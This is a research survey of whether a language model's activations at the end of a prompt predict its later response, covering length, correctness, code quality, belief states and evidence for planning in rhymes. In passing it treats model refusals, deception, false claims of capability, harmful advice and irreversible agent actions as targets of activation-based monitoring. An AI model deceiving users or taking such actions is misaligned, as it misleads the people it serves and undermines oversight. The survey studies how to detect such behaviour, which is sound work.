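The theorem also has little bearing on ordinary prompts in general. It rules out a probe that is right on every input, but not one that is right on 99.9 per cent of them. It is also asymptotic, so it applies only once inputs are long enough, and Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that a transformer may solve such problems easily when inputs are short. The construction shows that a suitable transformer exists, but not that training produces one. Many behaviours of interest probably depend on features such as the topic or tone of the request, which the layers can work out in one pass. The limit is most likely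 to matter when the outcome depends on a long calculation, such as whether a model's proof will succeed or its program will find a solution.

### Tool results and replies

The chain rule covers only the tokens that the model itself writes. In a conversation or an agent's task, other tokens come from users, search engines and programs. Write X for the prompt, m₁ and m₂ for the model's first two turns, and u for the reply or tool result between them:

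P(m₁, u, m₂ | X) = P(m₁ | X) × Q(u | X, m₁) × P(m₂ | X, m₁, u)

The weights and the prompt fix both P factors for any given u, but Q depends on the outside world. Once the model has read the prompt, how it would respond to each possible input is settled, but the input itself is still unknown.

Suppose the model looks up the bridge's latest inspection report before it answers. It warns the user 98 per cent of the time if the report lists the bridge as closed, and 5 per cent of the time if the report lists it as open. When one report in ten lists the bridge as closed, the overall chance of a warning is 0.1 × 0.98 + 0.9 × 0.05, or about 14 per cent. When six in ten do, as might happen after a flood, the chance is about 61 per cent. The activations on the prompt are the same in both cases, so a probe trained before the flood would still predict 14 per cent afterwards, and it would be wrong even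 though the model had not changed.

Researchers can avoid this problem by recording activations again after each tool result, since the new input is then part of the text. But a forecast from these new activations comes later, possibly after the agent has taken an action that it can't undo. To forecast from the original prompt, researchers also need a model of the users and tools, and the accuracy of that model will limit the accuracy of the forecast.

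### What one activation can reveal

A probe usually reads one activation at one layer, while the model continues from the whole cache. The cache of a 1,000-token prompt takes up over 300 MiB in a model with 70 billion parameters, at the 320 KiB per token given earlier. One activation in a model of that size typically has 8,192 numbers and takes up 16 KiB, about a twenty-thousandth of the cache's size. Some probes do better when they read all the prompt's tokens instead of only the last.

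*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts lead to different activations at the last position, and that this remains true during training. In principle, then, the last activation identifies the whole prompt, and the prompt and the weights fix the probability of every response. The activation's size alone therefore doesn't show that it lacks information. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) studies the related task of recovering a text from the top-layer activations at all its positions, which has only one correct answer but is difficult to do efficiently.

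Limited precision weakens the result for long prompts. An activation of 16,384 numbers at 16 bits each holds 262,144 bits, and identifying one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17. Beyond roughly 15,500 tokens, there are more possible prompts than possible activations, so some prompts must share an activation. For shorter prompts, the practical obstacle is more likely to be the probe than a lack of information in the activation.

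A linear probe can miss information that an activation contains. Suppose two numbers in the activation are each 0 or 1, all four combinations are equally common, and the model refuses when exactly one of the two is 1. The two numbers then determine whether the model refuses. But no straight line separates (0, 1) and (1, 0) from (0, 0) and (1, 1), so a linear probe gets at most three of the four combinations right. Its 75 per cent accuracy would suggest that the activation contains only some of the information needed to predict refusals, when it contains all of it.

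Yidou-Weng and colleagues give some idea of how far ahead a simple readout can predict. They trained a linear map from a language model's activation to the starting state of a simpler model, which then predicted the continuation. They compared its perplexity, the exponential of the average surprise per token, with that of a simple model that had to process the prompt itself. Using the activation cut perplexity by 60 per cent for the next token but by only 10 to 15 per cent overall, with the largest gains in the next few tokens. The smaller overall gain may partly reflect the limits of the simpler model, which had to predict everything that followed from the starting state.

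### Beliefs about the source of a text

Some activations do contain information about more than the next token. The clearest evidence comes from Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, who trained small transformers on text from processes they had designed themselves. Each process was a hidden Markov model, a machine with a few hidden states that emits a token whenever it moves from one state to the next. A reader sees only the tokens and has to infer the state. The best possible reader keeps a *belief state*, a probability for each hidden state, and updates it after each token x:

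η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

Here η is the old belief, written as a row of probabilities, and each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of emitting x while moving from one state to another. The denominator is the total probability of x, and dividing by it makes the new belief η′ sum to 1.

One of their examples is a process that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random 0 or 1, and repeats. A reader who doesn't know where the cycle started and sees "01" can be sure that the random digit comes next, because a random digit is always followed by 0. For a reader who sees "10", the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The next digit therefore has the same probabilities in both cases, but the digit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has a 75 per cent chance of being 1 in the second. A reader who kept only the next-digit probabilities couldn't tell the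 two cases apart.

Shai and colleagues used linear regression to predict the belief state from the activations. For a process with three hidden states, the possible beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle, and the regression recovered that pattern from the top layer. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled the beliefs among the activations. Another process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of them was 1. For this process, the regression needed the activations from all the layers together because no single layer represented the beliefs well. Distances between the recovered beliefs matched distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31).

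A probe on one layer would therefore have missed much of what this network represented about the future. Shai and colleagues also mention a hand-built transformer that solves the same task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so good prediction doesn't guarantee that a linear probe will work.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports similar representations in six off-the-shelf language models. The language models read 20,000-letter sequences generated by 40 hidden Markov models, most of them newly designed. After 15,000 letters, linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Replacing the belief in the activations at the last ten positions moved the next-token prediction towards the one the new belief implied, while inserting a random belief did not.

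Natural text gives weaker results. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, had a language model write ordinary prose while a hidden process with eight states steered it, then trained a small transformer on the prose. Activations at the best layer predicted the belief state with an R² of 0.49. A readout from the activations identified the current hidden state correctly 58 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for an ideal observer who knew the process and the writing model.

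In these experiments, the beliefs are about the process that produced the text, not the model's own future output. After "01", for example, the correct belief implies that the next digit is random. A model that gives 0 a probability of 0.51 has learned this almost perfectly, but with greedy decoding it will write 0 every time. A probe for the belief would describe the process correctly but would be wrong about every rollout in which the process would have produced a 1.

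The two kinds of forecast agree if the model's predictions match the process exactly and the software samples from them unchanged. Balcells and colleagues found that the predictions do not match exactly. For most combinations of model and process, a small readout trained on the true probabilities predicted the next letter from the activations better than the model's own output did. During a rollout, the model continues from its own tokens, so any such errors become part of the text it reads next.

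The gap may be wider in a chat, because the prompt comes largely from a user and the response comes from an assistant trained to behave in a particular way. An accurate belief that the user is a nervous engineer helps predict the user's next message, but the assistant's reply also depends on how it was trained to treat nervous engineers. Balcells and colleagues tested their interventions only on next-token prediction, and they leave open whether the extra information in the belief state affects predictions further ahead.

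## How much of a response can be predicted before its first token?

Probes on a model's activations at the end of the prompt can predict roughly how long its response will be, whether its answer will be correct and how maintainable its code will be. These predictions are usually clearly more accurate than a constant guess. But a program that uses only the prompt's wording can often achieve part of that improvement, and not every study measures how much.

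Early work predicted only a few tokens ahead. *Future Lens* (Pal et al., 2023) did this from a single activation. More recent studies predict properties of the whole response.

### Length

Length is convenient to start with because a program can label every response exactly. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to predict the number of tokens in a response from the activations of all layers at the last prompt position. They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on up to seven datasets. Their baseline prediction was the dataset's median length, the constant with the smallest average error.

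Some prompts were instructions to count down from a given number to zero, which fixed the response's length. On these, the probe's average error for Llama-3.1-8B was 5 tokens, compared with 150 for the baseline. On the natural-language datasets, the probe's error was between 57 and 88 per cent of the baseline's.

For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the researchers added two more comparisons. One was a ridge regression (a linear regression that penalises large weights) that used only the prompt's length and words. The other measured how much response length varies by chance. They drew ten new responses to each problem and predicted each one's length from the median length of the other nine.

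| Predictor | Average error in tokens |
|---|---|
| Median length for the dataset | 58.7 |
| Prompt length and words | 50.5 |
| Linear probe on activations | 42.3 |
| Median of nine other responses to the same prompt | 34.8 |

Because responses are sampled, no prediction from the prompt alone can be expected to do much better than the last row. The probe closes 69 per cent of the gap between the first row and the last, and the text-only regression closes 34 per cent. Very simple features of the text are therefore enough to get about half of the probe's advantage over a constant guess. A stronger text model might close more of the gap.

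These results cover only responses that ended within 1,024 tokens. On GSM8K, that limit excluded less than 1 per cent of Llama's responses, but on OpenThoughts-1k, a set of problems that call for long reasoning, it excluded 31 to 37.5 per cent. The probe's score on OpenThoughts-1k therefore does not show whether it can predict the longest responses, which take the most compute to generate.

Some information about a response's length appears only as the model writes it. Merzouk and colleagues trained a second linear probe to predict the number of remaining tokens from the activation at each position in the response. They compared it with a countdown that starts from the forecast at the end of the prompt and subtracts one for each token. The second probe was better by more than one token in 13 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. For Llama on GSM8K, its average error was 36.6 tokens, compared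 with 44.0 for the countdown.

In Qwen3-4B, this probe's estimate rose by an average of 73 tokens when the model wrote "Wait", a word that often introduces a correction. The probe may have detected that more work was coming, or it may have learned only that long passages tend to follow that word.

Models are poor at estimating the length of their own responses. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, asked models how many tokens their answers would take. For base models, which have had no chat training, the estimates had almost no rank correlation with the actual lengths. Most chat models did only slightly better. Probes on the same models' activations predicted length much better, so the activations contain information about length that the models don't use in their estimates, at least when prompted this way.

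It is unclear whether the models use this information when they write. Merzouk and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B with the direction from their second probe. At layer 24, the average response to a GSM8K problem ranged from 155 to 283 tokens depending on the strength and sign of the steering, compared with 227 without it. At layer 8, moderate steering towards longer responses made them shorter. The researchers didn't try random directions of the same size, and they acknowledge that steering doesn't show that the unaltered model relies on the direction.

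### Content

Dong and colleagues also tried to predict what a response would contain. In one task, they gave a model the first sentence of a story and asked it to add a sentence introducing a new animal. In another, the model had to explain its reasoning before choosing one of several answers. In a third, it solved mathematics problems. The researchers trained small neural networks with one hidden layer to predict the animal, the chosen answer and the number of steps in the solution. They used chat and base versions of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and took one greedy response to each prompt.

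In the animal task, the researchers kept each model's four most common animals and balanced their numbers, so a random guess is right a quarter of the time. They also dropped responses that named an animal in the first two words, so the first word doesn't reveal the answer. The probes beat random guessing on both content tasks and predicted step counts that correlated with the real ones. Both results held when the researchers trained the probes on one dataset and tested them on another of the same kind, though the step-count predictions were less accurate. Within a model family, the probes predicted better for larger models.

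These scores combine activations at the end of the prompt with activations from partway through the response. To get the extra data, the researchers cut responses off several tokens before the animal or answer appeared. A response that already mentions a pond makes "frog" much easier to predict. A separate test measured accuracy at different points in the response. For the animal task, accuracy was high near the start, fell in the middle and rose again just before the animal appeared.

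A second difficulty is that the baseline is random guessing, although the prompt may strongly suggest the response. One question asks where Sammy might go to be where the people are, and the options include "populated areas" and "the desert". Anyone who can answer this can probably predict the model's choice without seeing its activations. Similarly, a story that opens by a pond favours some animals over others. The results show that the activations contain information about later words, but not how much of that information goes beyond what a good reader would infer from the prompt.

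Dong and colleagues call their finding "response planning". Merzouk and colleagues avoid the word "plan" for their results because they haven't shown that the model uses the information the probe detects.

### Correctness

Whether an answer will be correct depends on the model as well as the question, so forecasts of correctness are a better test of whether activations add anything to the text. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, ran this test on six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the activation at the last token of each question, had the model answer at temperature zero and marked the answer right or wrong. Their direction is the difference between the average activations of the two groups. With μ₁ for the average over correct answers and μ₀ for the average over wrong ones, the score of a new question with activation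 h is

score(h) = (h − (μ₀ + μ₁)/2) · w / |w|, where w = μ₁ − μ₀

A high score means the activation lies on the same side as the activations for questions the model answered correctly. The researchers got the direction w from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and tested it on other TriviaQA questions and on five datasets they had not used to find it. For comparison, they trained two kinds of text-only classifier on the same trivia questions. The classifiers' input was an embedding of the question, a list of 3,072 numbers from a separate OpenAI model, not the activations of the model under study. The table shows the range of AUROCs over the six models.

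| Test questions | Direction in activations | Text only, logistic regression | Text only, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.83–0.90 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.52–0.62 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.61–0.67 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.38–0.51 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.59 |
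| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.53–0.56 |

On trivia, the boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, beat the direction for every model, by 0.03 to 0.11, so the text was enough for forecasts on questions like those in the training set. On birth years, cities, arithmetic and medals, the direction beat both text-only classifiers in every case except Qwen2.5-7B on medals. This is good evidence that the activations carry a signal that is hard to get from the wording and remains useful when the topic changes.

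The comparison isn't quite even, because the researchers changed both the method and the input. Boosted trees can learn, for example, that a model does badly on opera, which won't help with city names. A difference of averages is less able to capture such details. Applying that method to the text embeddings too would show how much of the advantage comes from the activations.

The signal may partly reflect how well known the subject is. Among the birth-year questions that Mistral-7B answered correctly, those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein had some of the highest scores. Most language models can probably answer these questions correctly, so a high score need not reflect anything specific to Mistral. Questions to which a model replied "I don't know" had lower scores than questions it answered wrongly, which suggests that the direction is related to whether the model attempts an answer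 as well as whether the answer is right.

The researchers also asked the models to state their confidence as a percentage. This percentage usually predicted success less well than the direction did, but for Llama 3.3 70B on arithmetic it predicted success better, with an AUROC of 0.91 against 0.84.

On GSM8K, the direction's AUROC stayed close to chance however many trivia questions the researchers used for training. The activations do contain some information about success on these problems, since a direction trained on GSM8K itself classified 65 to 67 per cent of held-out problems correctly, compared with 50 per cent for the direction from TriviaQA. These figures appear to give right and wrong answers equal weight, because the models got most of the problems wrong and always predicting failure would otherwise score higher. Lugoloobi and colleagues' probes also had some success after training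 on mathematics problems. A probe that predicts correct factual recall may therefore be of little use for predicting correct calculation, even in the same model.

### Code quality

Wakamatsu and colleagues forecast two scores for Python code that a program can compute automatically. One counts the warnings from a code checker in relation to the number of statements. The other is the maintainability index:

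MI = 100 × (171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 C − 16.2 ln L) / 171

The maintainability index is calculated from the number of lines of code, how much the code branches, and its size as measured by its operators and operands. Negative results count as zero, and higher scores are better. The researchers trained a small neural network for each of four models on 2,695 tasks from four benchmarks. The predicted and actual scores had an average rank correlation of 0.57 for the warnings and 0.65 for the maintainability index. The correlation was significant in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, and in most of them the predictions also worked on a benchmark that the network had not seen in training.

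Many of these forecasts may partly be forecasts of length. In the formula, doubling both L and V lowers the index by about 8.7 points, which is close to the average gap of 8.5 points between the best and worst working programs when several models solved the same task. A probe that predicted only whether the code would be long or short might therefore achieve a good part of the correlation.

The researchers also used the forecasts to choose between models. For each task that at least two models were known to solve, they picked whichever of those models had the best predicted score. This achieved 59.5 per cent of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought over random ones, and it beat methods that used no activations. Adding a forecast from an embedding of the prompt's text raised the figure only to 60.7 per cent, so the text contributed little beyond what the activations already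 provided. In practice, a developer would also need to know which models will write working code, but this test assumed that was known.

### The average activation of an answer

Each forecast described so far is of one chosen property. He and Jiralerspong instead forecast a summary of the answer's activations, from which other probes can decode many properties. They call their predictors context-answer metamodels because these are models trained on another model's activations before and during its answers.

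He and Jiralerspong computed the target by averaging first over the tokens of each answer and then over the four rollouts they drew for each prompt at temperature 1. For layer 18 of Qwen3.5-9B, their main test case, the target has 4,096 numbers. The 500,000 training prompts came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots.

They compared four predictors:

- The ridge predictor is a linear map from the activation at the last prompt token to the average answer activation.
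- The MLP is a neural network with three layers. In its standard form, it divides the prompt into 32 stretches, averages the activations in each and learns how much weight to give each stretch.
- The Gaussian predictor takes the MLP's forecast as its centre and adds a bell-shaped spread, estimated from how rollouts for the same prompt differ.
- The flow predictor starts from random noise and moves it in small steps towards a plausible answer activation. Repeating this with new noise gives a sample of possible answers.

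According to He and Jiralerspong, the closest earlier work is *Affine Anticipation*, a 2026 preprint by Jiralerspong, Ramanathan and colleagues. It also used 500,000 prompts and applied linear and nonlinear maps to predict an averaged answer activation from the last prompt token, but it sampled only one answer per prompt. An affine map is a linear map plus a constant. The preprint's subtitle describes answer representations as "largely linearly predictable from context".

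The newer results support that description for ordinary prompts. The table gives R² for the average answer activation. WeirdChat is a catalogue of prompts that lead models to behave unexpectedly, and IFEval tests whether models follow precise instructions. Neither set was used to train the predictors.

| Predictor and input | LMSYS | WeirdChat | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge, last token | 0.784 | 0.610 | 0.500 |
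| MLP, last token | 0.842 | 0.664 | 0.538 |
| MLP, 32 stretches | 0.874 | 0.731 | 0.684 |
| MLP, all prompt tokens | 0.881 | 0.759 | 0.718 |
| Flow, all prompt tokens | 0.860 | 0.752 | 0.712 |

A linear map from one activation thus accounts for over three quarters of the variation between prompts on LMSYS, but only half on IFEval. Using all the prompt's tokens helps most on unfamiliar prompts, raising the MLP's R² by 0.18 on IFEval compared with 0.04 on LMSYS. This fits the earlier point that a probe on one activation may miss information that the model can retrieve from the cache.

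The linear map did best with few training prompts, but the neural networks overtook it as the number of prompts grew. Adding more rollouts per prompt mattered less. With 100,000 prompts, going from four to sixteen rollouts per prompt raised the MLP's R² from 0.860 to 0.870.

### From an average activation to an act

A forecast can have a high R² for the average activation without predicting what the model will do. Much of the variation between answers probably comes from their language, topic and format. Suppose the direction for harmful advice accounts for 1 per cent of the variation. A forecast that captured none of the variation along this direction but predicted everything else perfectly would still have an R² of 0.99. Averaging over an answer's tokens can also hide brief acts. A command that deletes a file may take up 5 tokens of a 500-token answer, and so contribute only 1 per cent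 of the average.

Averaging activations over rollouts can also make a probe's probabilities wrong. Suppose a model refuses a request in one rollout out of ten, and a refusal probe on the finished answer gives log-odds of +6 if the answer is a refusal and −6 otherwise. The average log-odds are then 0.1 × 6 − 0.9 × 6 = −4.8, so applying the probe to the average activation gives a refusal probability of 0.8 per cent, although the model refuses 10 per cent of the time. Applying the probe to each rollout and then averaging the probabilities gives about 10 per cent. This is why the Gaussian and flow predictors forecast a whole distribution of answers.

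To test whether their forecasts were still useful for predicting behaviour, He and Jiralerspong trained new versions of the predictors on a mixture of LMSYS and WeirdChat prompts. Another language model, GPT-6 Luna, labelled four answers to each WeirdChat prompt for four overlapping groups of behaviour: any of the target behaviours, safety failures, content about self-harm or eating disorders, and deception or false claims of capability. The researchers trained linear probes on the activations of real answers and applied the probes to the forecasts.

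They compared forecasting with direct probes, which predict the behaviour from the prompt's activations without forecasting the answer. On the held-out prompts, the MLP's forecast gave a higher AUPRC than the best direct probe in all four groups, though some gains were small. The Gaussian predictor did about as well as the MLP on self-harm and deception, and the flow predictor's results varied with the behaviour. Forecasting a whole distribution didn't consistently improve on forecasting the average, despite the problem with averages just described.

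The predictor computes its forecast from the prompt's activations, so the forecast can't contain more information about behaviour than they do. It can still beat the direct probe, probably because of the training data. The direct probes learned from 1,596 labelled prompts, while the forecasters also learned from 500,000 unlabelled ones how features of a prompt relate to features of its answer.

The study also includes a reference probe that reads the activations of the finished answer. This probe can score four answers to the same prompt differently, whereas a forecast from the prompt must give all four the same probability. Part of any difference between the two therefore comes from sampling. The labels also add uncertainty, because the researchers did not check them extensively against human judgments.

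### How much the answers will vary

Predicting the spread of a model's answers to a prompt could show which prompts need more testing. A few rollouts are enough if the answers are nearly all alike, but they could miss an occasional harmful answer if the spread is wide. He and Jiralerspong tested whether their predictors could rank prompts by the spread of their answers, and compared the predicted spread with the real one. In this comparison, each predictor used the target model's own prompt activations and was trained on 100,000 prompts.

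| Model and predictor | Rank correlation with the real spread | Predicted variance divided by real variance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, Gaussian | 0.83 | 1.52 |
| Qwen3.5, flow | 0.76 | 1.14 |
| Gemma 4, Gaussian | 0.01 | 2.41 |
| Gemma 4, flow | 0.37 | 2.31 |

For Qwen3.5, the predictors identified fairly well which prompts would produce varied answers. For Gemma 4, a 12-billion-parameter model from Google, the Gaussian predictor could not do this, and both predictors overestimated the variance by more than a factor of two. The MLP still predicted Gemma's average answer with an R² of 0.846, nearly as high as for Qwen3.5, so accurate predictions of the average do not guarantee accurate predictions of the variance.

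The fitting procedure for the Gaussian could select either one spread for all prompts or a spread that depends on the prompt. For Gemma it always selected a single spread, which can't rank prompts, and this explains the Gaussian result. In the main experiment on Qwen3.5, the procedure also selected a single spread until the training set reached 200,000 prompts, when the rank correlation jumped to 0.82. The Gemma experiment stopped at 100,000 prompts and used four rollouts per prompt, compared with eight for Qwen3.5 in the table, so more data might help. But the flow predictor was also much weaker on Gemma, and He and Jiralerspong leave the reason open.

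### Does the signal concern the model or the prompt?

He and Jiralerspong report no text-only baseline, but another of their experiments serves a similar purpose. They gave the prompts to an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, and used its activations to forecast the answers of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. Qwen2.5's activations can't reflect anything that happens inside the other two models when they read the prompt.

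| Model whose answers the MLP forecasts | R² from Qwen2.5's activations | R² from the model's own activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.806 | 0.856 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.819 | 0.846 |

A forecast of Qwen3.5's average answers leaves 14 per cent of their variation unexplained when it uses Qwen3.5's own activations, and 19 per cent when it uses Qwen2.5's. The two models come from the same developer and may have learned similar habits, which could help the forecast. But using Qwen2.5's activations loses even less accuracy for Gemma 4, which comes from a different developer and has its own tokeniser and training data. The forecasts therefore seem to rely mostly on information that any capable model extracts from the prompt, such as its topic and the kind of answer it calls for.

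The forecasts can still reflect how the target model behaves. The predictor was trained on answers by Qwen3.5 or Gemma 4, so it could learn how that model usually responds to a given kind of prompt. If Gemma tends to answer medical questions with a list of warnings, Qwen2.5's activations only have to show that the question is medical. Monitoring could therefore work well without examining the internals of the model that writes the answer.

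The remaining advantage of a model's own activations, 0.05 for Qwen3.5 and 0.03 for Gemma 4, could come from information about its upcoming answer. It could also come from a better representation of the prompt, since both models are newer and larger than Qwen2.5-7B. Forecasting their answers from the activations of an equally capable third model would help separate the two explanations.

An average over all prompts is also a weak test of whether a forecast captures what is particular to a model. Suppose two models behave alike on 98 per cent of prompts, but on the other 2 per cent one refuses and the other complies. A forecaster could get that 2 per cent entirely wrong with little effect on its overall R², even though knowing which model is answering matters most there. A more direct test would use only prompts on which the models differ.

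Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' questions would suit this purpose. Their six models correctly answered between 46 and 80 per cent of the questions about cities, so there must be many questions that one model can answer and another can't. If Mistral's activations predicted Mistral's mistakes on those questions better than Llama's activations did, the signal would reflect Mistral's own knowledge as well as the difficulty of the question.

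## Has the model decided before it starts to write?

In rhyming and grammar tasks, changing what a model has computed by the end of the prompt can change several of the words that follow. But when a model reasons at length before a choice, such as whether to call a tool or refuse a request, the evidence fits an early leaning better than a settled decision, because on many prompts the reasoning can still lead to either choice.

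### What would count as a decision

Suppose a probe on the prompt's activations predicts whether a model will end its answer by advising the user to stay off the bridge. This could mean only that the outcome is predictable from features of the prompt that usually lead to that advice. It could also mean that the activations encode the advice itself, as a plan. Or it could mean that this plan causes the model to give the advice.

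Showing that the outcome is predictable requires a good score on new prompts and a comparison with simpler forecasts. Predictability is only weak evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that a probe could predict many future tokens of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, although the task requires no plan.

To show that the activations represent a plan, researchers also have to rule out that the probe detects only the topic or difficulty of the request. They can do this by testing the probe on similar prompts that lead to different outcomes. To show that the plan causes the outcome, they have to change the representation before the model writes, without editing later activations, and find that the outcome changes in the predicted direction. An arbitrary change of the same size should not have the same effect.

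Hanna and Ameisen add the condition that the plan must shape the words leading up to its goal. A model given "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But "is" would come next in any case, so the representation hasn't shaped the words before "Austin".

### Computing now for later tokens

A probe can forecast later text even if the model computes nothing specifically for later use. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) distinguish two explanations for why activations carry information about later tokens. In *pre-caching*, the model computes information to help with a later token, even though it is irrelevant to the next one. In *breadcrumbs*, the model computes what helps with the next token, and the same information happens to help later. For example, a prompt's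 topic helps to predict both the next word and a word 200 tokens later.

Ordinary training can produce pre-caching because later positions attend to earlier ones. Write ℓⱼ for the prediction error at position j, and θᵢ for the weights as the network uses them at position i. Training adds up the derivatives

∂ℓⱼ / ∂θᵢ, for all i ≤ j

The terms with i = j reward computation that improves the prediction at its own position, while those with i < j reward computation that improves a later prediction. Wu and colleagues trained a model without the i < j terms, which they call myopic training, and measured how much worse it performed.

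The first experiment used a task designed to call for pre-caching. At each position, a two-layer transformer received a random number x and a random switch. It had to output x if the switch was off, or the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten positions if it was on. Computing sin(10x) as soon as x arrives doesn't help at that position, but it makes the later sums much easier. The ordinary model learned to do this, even when the switch was on only 1 per cent of the time and about nine in ten of the values were never needed. Its error ranged from 0.003 to 0.096, depending on how often the switch was on. The myopic model's error ranged from 0.97 to 1.26, where 1.26 is the error from always answering zero.

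On ordinary text, myopic training harmed performance far less. The average surprise per token was 3.28 nats for a small GPT-2 model with ordinary training, 3.40 for the myopic version, and 5.33 for a version that could not use earlier positions at all. The myopic model therefore kept about 94 per cent of the benefit of context, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation. In the Pythia family of models, the harm from myopic training grew with size, up to the largest model tested, at 2.8 billion parameters. These were small models trained on sequences of 64 tokens, so we can learn little from them about how far current models prepare for the end of a long response.

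A later study of Gemma 2, *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026), tested whether pre-caching explains why probes can predict later tokens. It trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places ahead. The maps relied less on pre-cached features than on features that help predict the immediate next token. This again supports the breadcrumbs explanation, at least over short distances.

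How far ahead a model computes also depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models trained on strings from a formal grammar mostly computed information about the next few tokens before writing, while models trained to find paths also computed comparatively more about later steps.

### Planning a rhyme

The best-known causal evidence for planning comes from a 2025 Anthropic study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. The researchers used a transcoder, an auxiliary network that reproduces the output of the model's feedforward steps from a large set of *features*. Most features are zero on any given text, and ideally each responds to a single concept.

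After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the newline between the two lines. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model ended the line with "habit" more often. It also changed the words before the rhyme, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they injected a planned word, such as "green", into 25 poems, the model ended its line with that word in 70 per cent of cases. In the poem where they compared positions, the intervention worked only at the newline.

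This is evidence that the model's activations at the newline can influence a word several words later, as well as the words leading up to it. But those activations represented more than one candidate, so the model hadn't necessarily settled on a word. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment on the same model.

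In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged the activations at the end of first lines with one rhyme sound, subtracted the average for another, and added 1.5 times the difference at a single token. In most models, the new rhyme then appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without steering.

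They also tested whether the earlier words of the second line made its rhyme predictable. After a first line ending in "brick", one model wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick". They removed the first line and the word "trick", then had the model complete what remained. In all the models, the completion belonged to the original rhyme family more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme at a similar rate, so the steering had changed the earlier words as well as the last one.

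A second experiment used questions whose answers need different articles, such as "an eye" and "a heart". In all 23 models, steering towards "heart" at the end of the question made "a" more common and "an" less common before the model reached the noun.

### Where the evidence for planning is weaker

Hanna and Ameisen found less planning in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Their simplest test was whether a model chose the right article for the noun it would write next. After "Someone who handles financial records is", for example, a model that expects to write "accountant" should choose "an". The largest model chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases where it was correct, while the two smallest always chose "a".

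The researchers then used transcoders to find features for the planned noun. Setting these features to zero made a correct "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made "an" more likely where the model had failed. Multiplying random features didn't help. Neither change had much effect where "a" was correct. "A" is much more common in English, so the model can probably choose it by default, and the plan makes a difference only when "an" is correct.

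The results for couplets were more mixed. At the end of the first line, the researchers suppressed the features for one rhyme and strengthened those for another. With this steering, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. Without it, the largest model produced the correct rhyme about 60 per cent of the time. To test whether the wording of the second line had adapted to the new rhyme, the researchers took second lines written with and without steering, removed the last words, and had the model complete both while steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced that rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the wording of the steered lines had not made it more likely.

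Maar and colleagues' test may be more sensitive, because it removes the first line and so measures the effect of the second line's wording alone. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the first line and the steering both affect the rhyme and could hide a small effect from the wording. Their method also missed a fair number of rhyme features, which would weaken the steering.

The traced circuit suggests that much of the computation for the rhyme happens late. Near the end of the second line, features for the approaching line ending made the model attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyming sound. A probe at the end of the prompt could find this sound before the model had chosen a word.

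The position of an intervention affects how strongly it supports a claim of planning. *Where's the Plan?* replaced the activation at one position with the activation from a different first line. In Gemma-3-27B, this changed the rhyme when done at the last word of the first line up to around layer 30, and at the newline after that. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had an effect only at the last word. Replacing the activation at the last word is much like replacing the word itself, so it shows that the rhyme depends on the prompt, which would be true of any rhyming program. The newline has no sound of its own, so an effect there is better evidence that the model has prepared something for the next line.

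In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's result in two smaller models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The prompts were four-line poems missing only the final rhyme word. In one poem, injecting a feature for "around" at the last prompt token raised that word's probability from about 0.00000005 to 0.46, while injecting it at earlier tokens had no effect. But the last prompt token comes immediately before the rhyme word, so the intervention changed only the next prediction. In a July 2026 correction, Jacopin reports that the newline had no causal effect in either model. So his result isn't evidence that these models plan a line in advance.

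Training may also affect how much a model plans. During ordinary pretraining, a model that fails to predict "an" still receives "an" as the next input, so its poor planning doesn't affect the text it continues from. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own text could encourage more planning, because the model then has to continue from its own mistakes.

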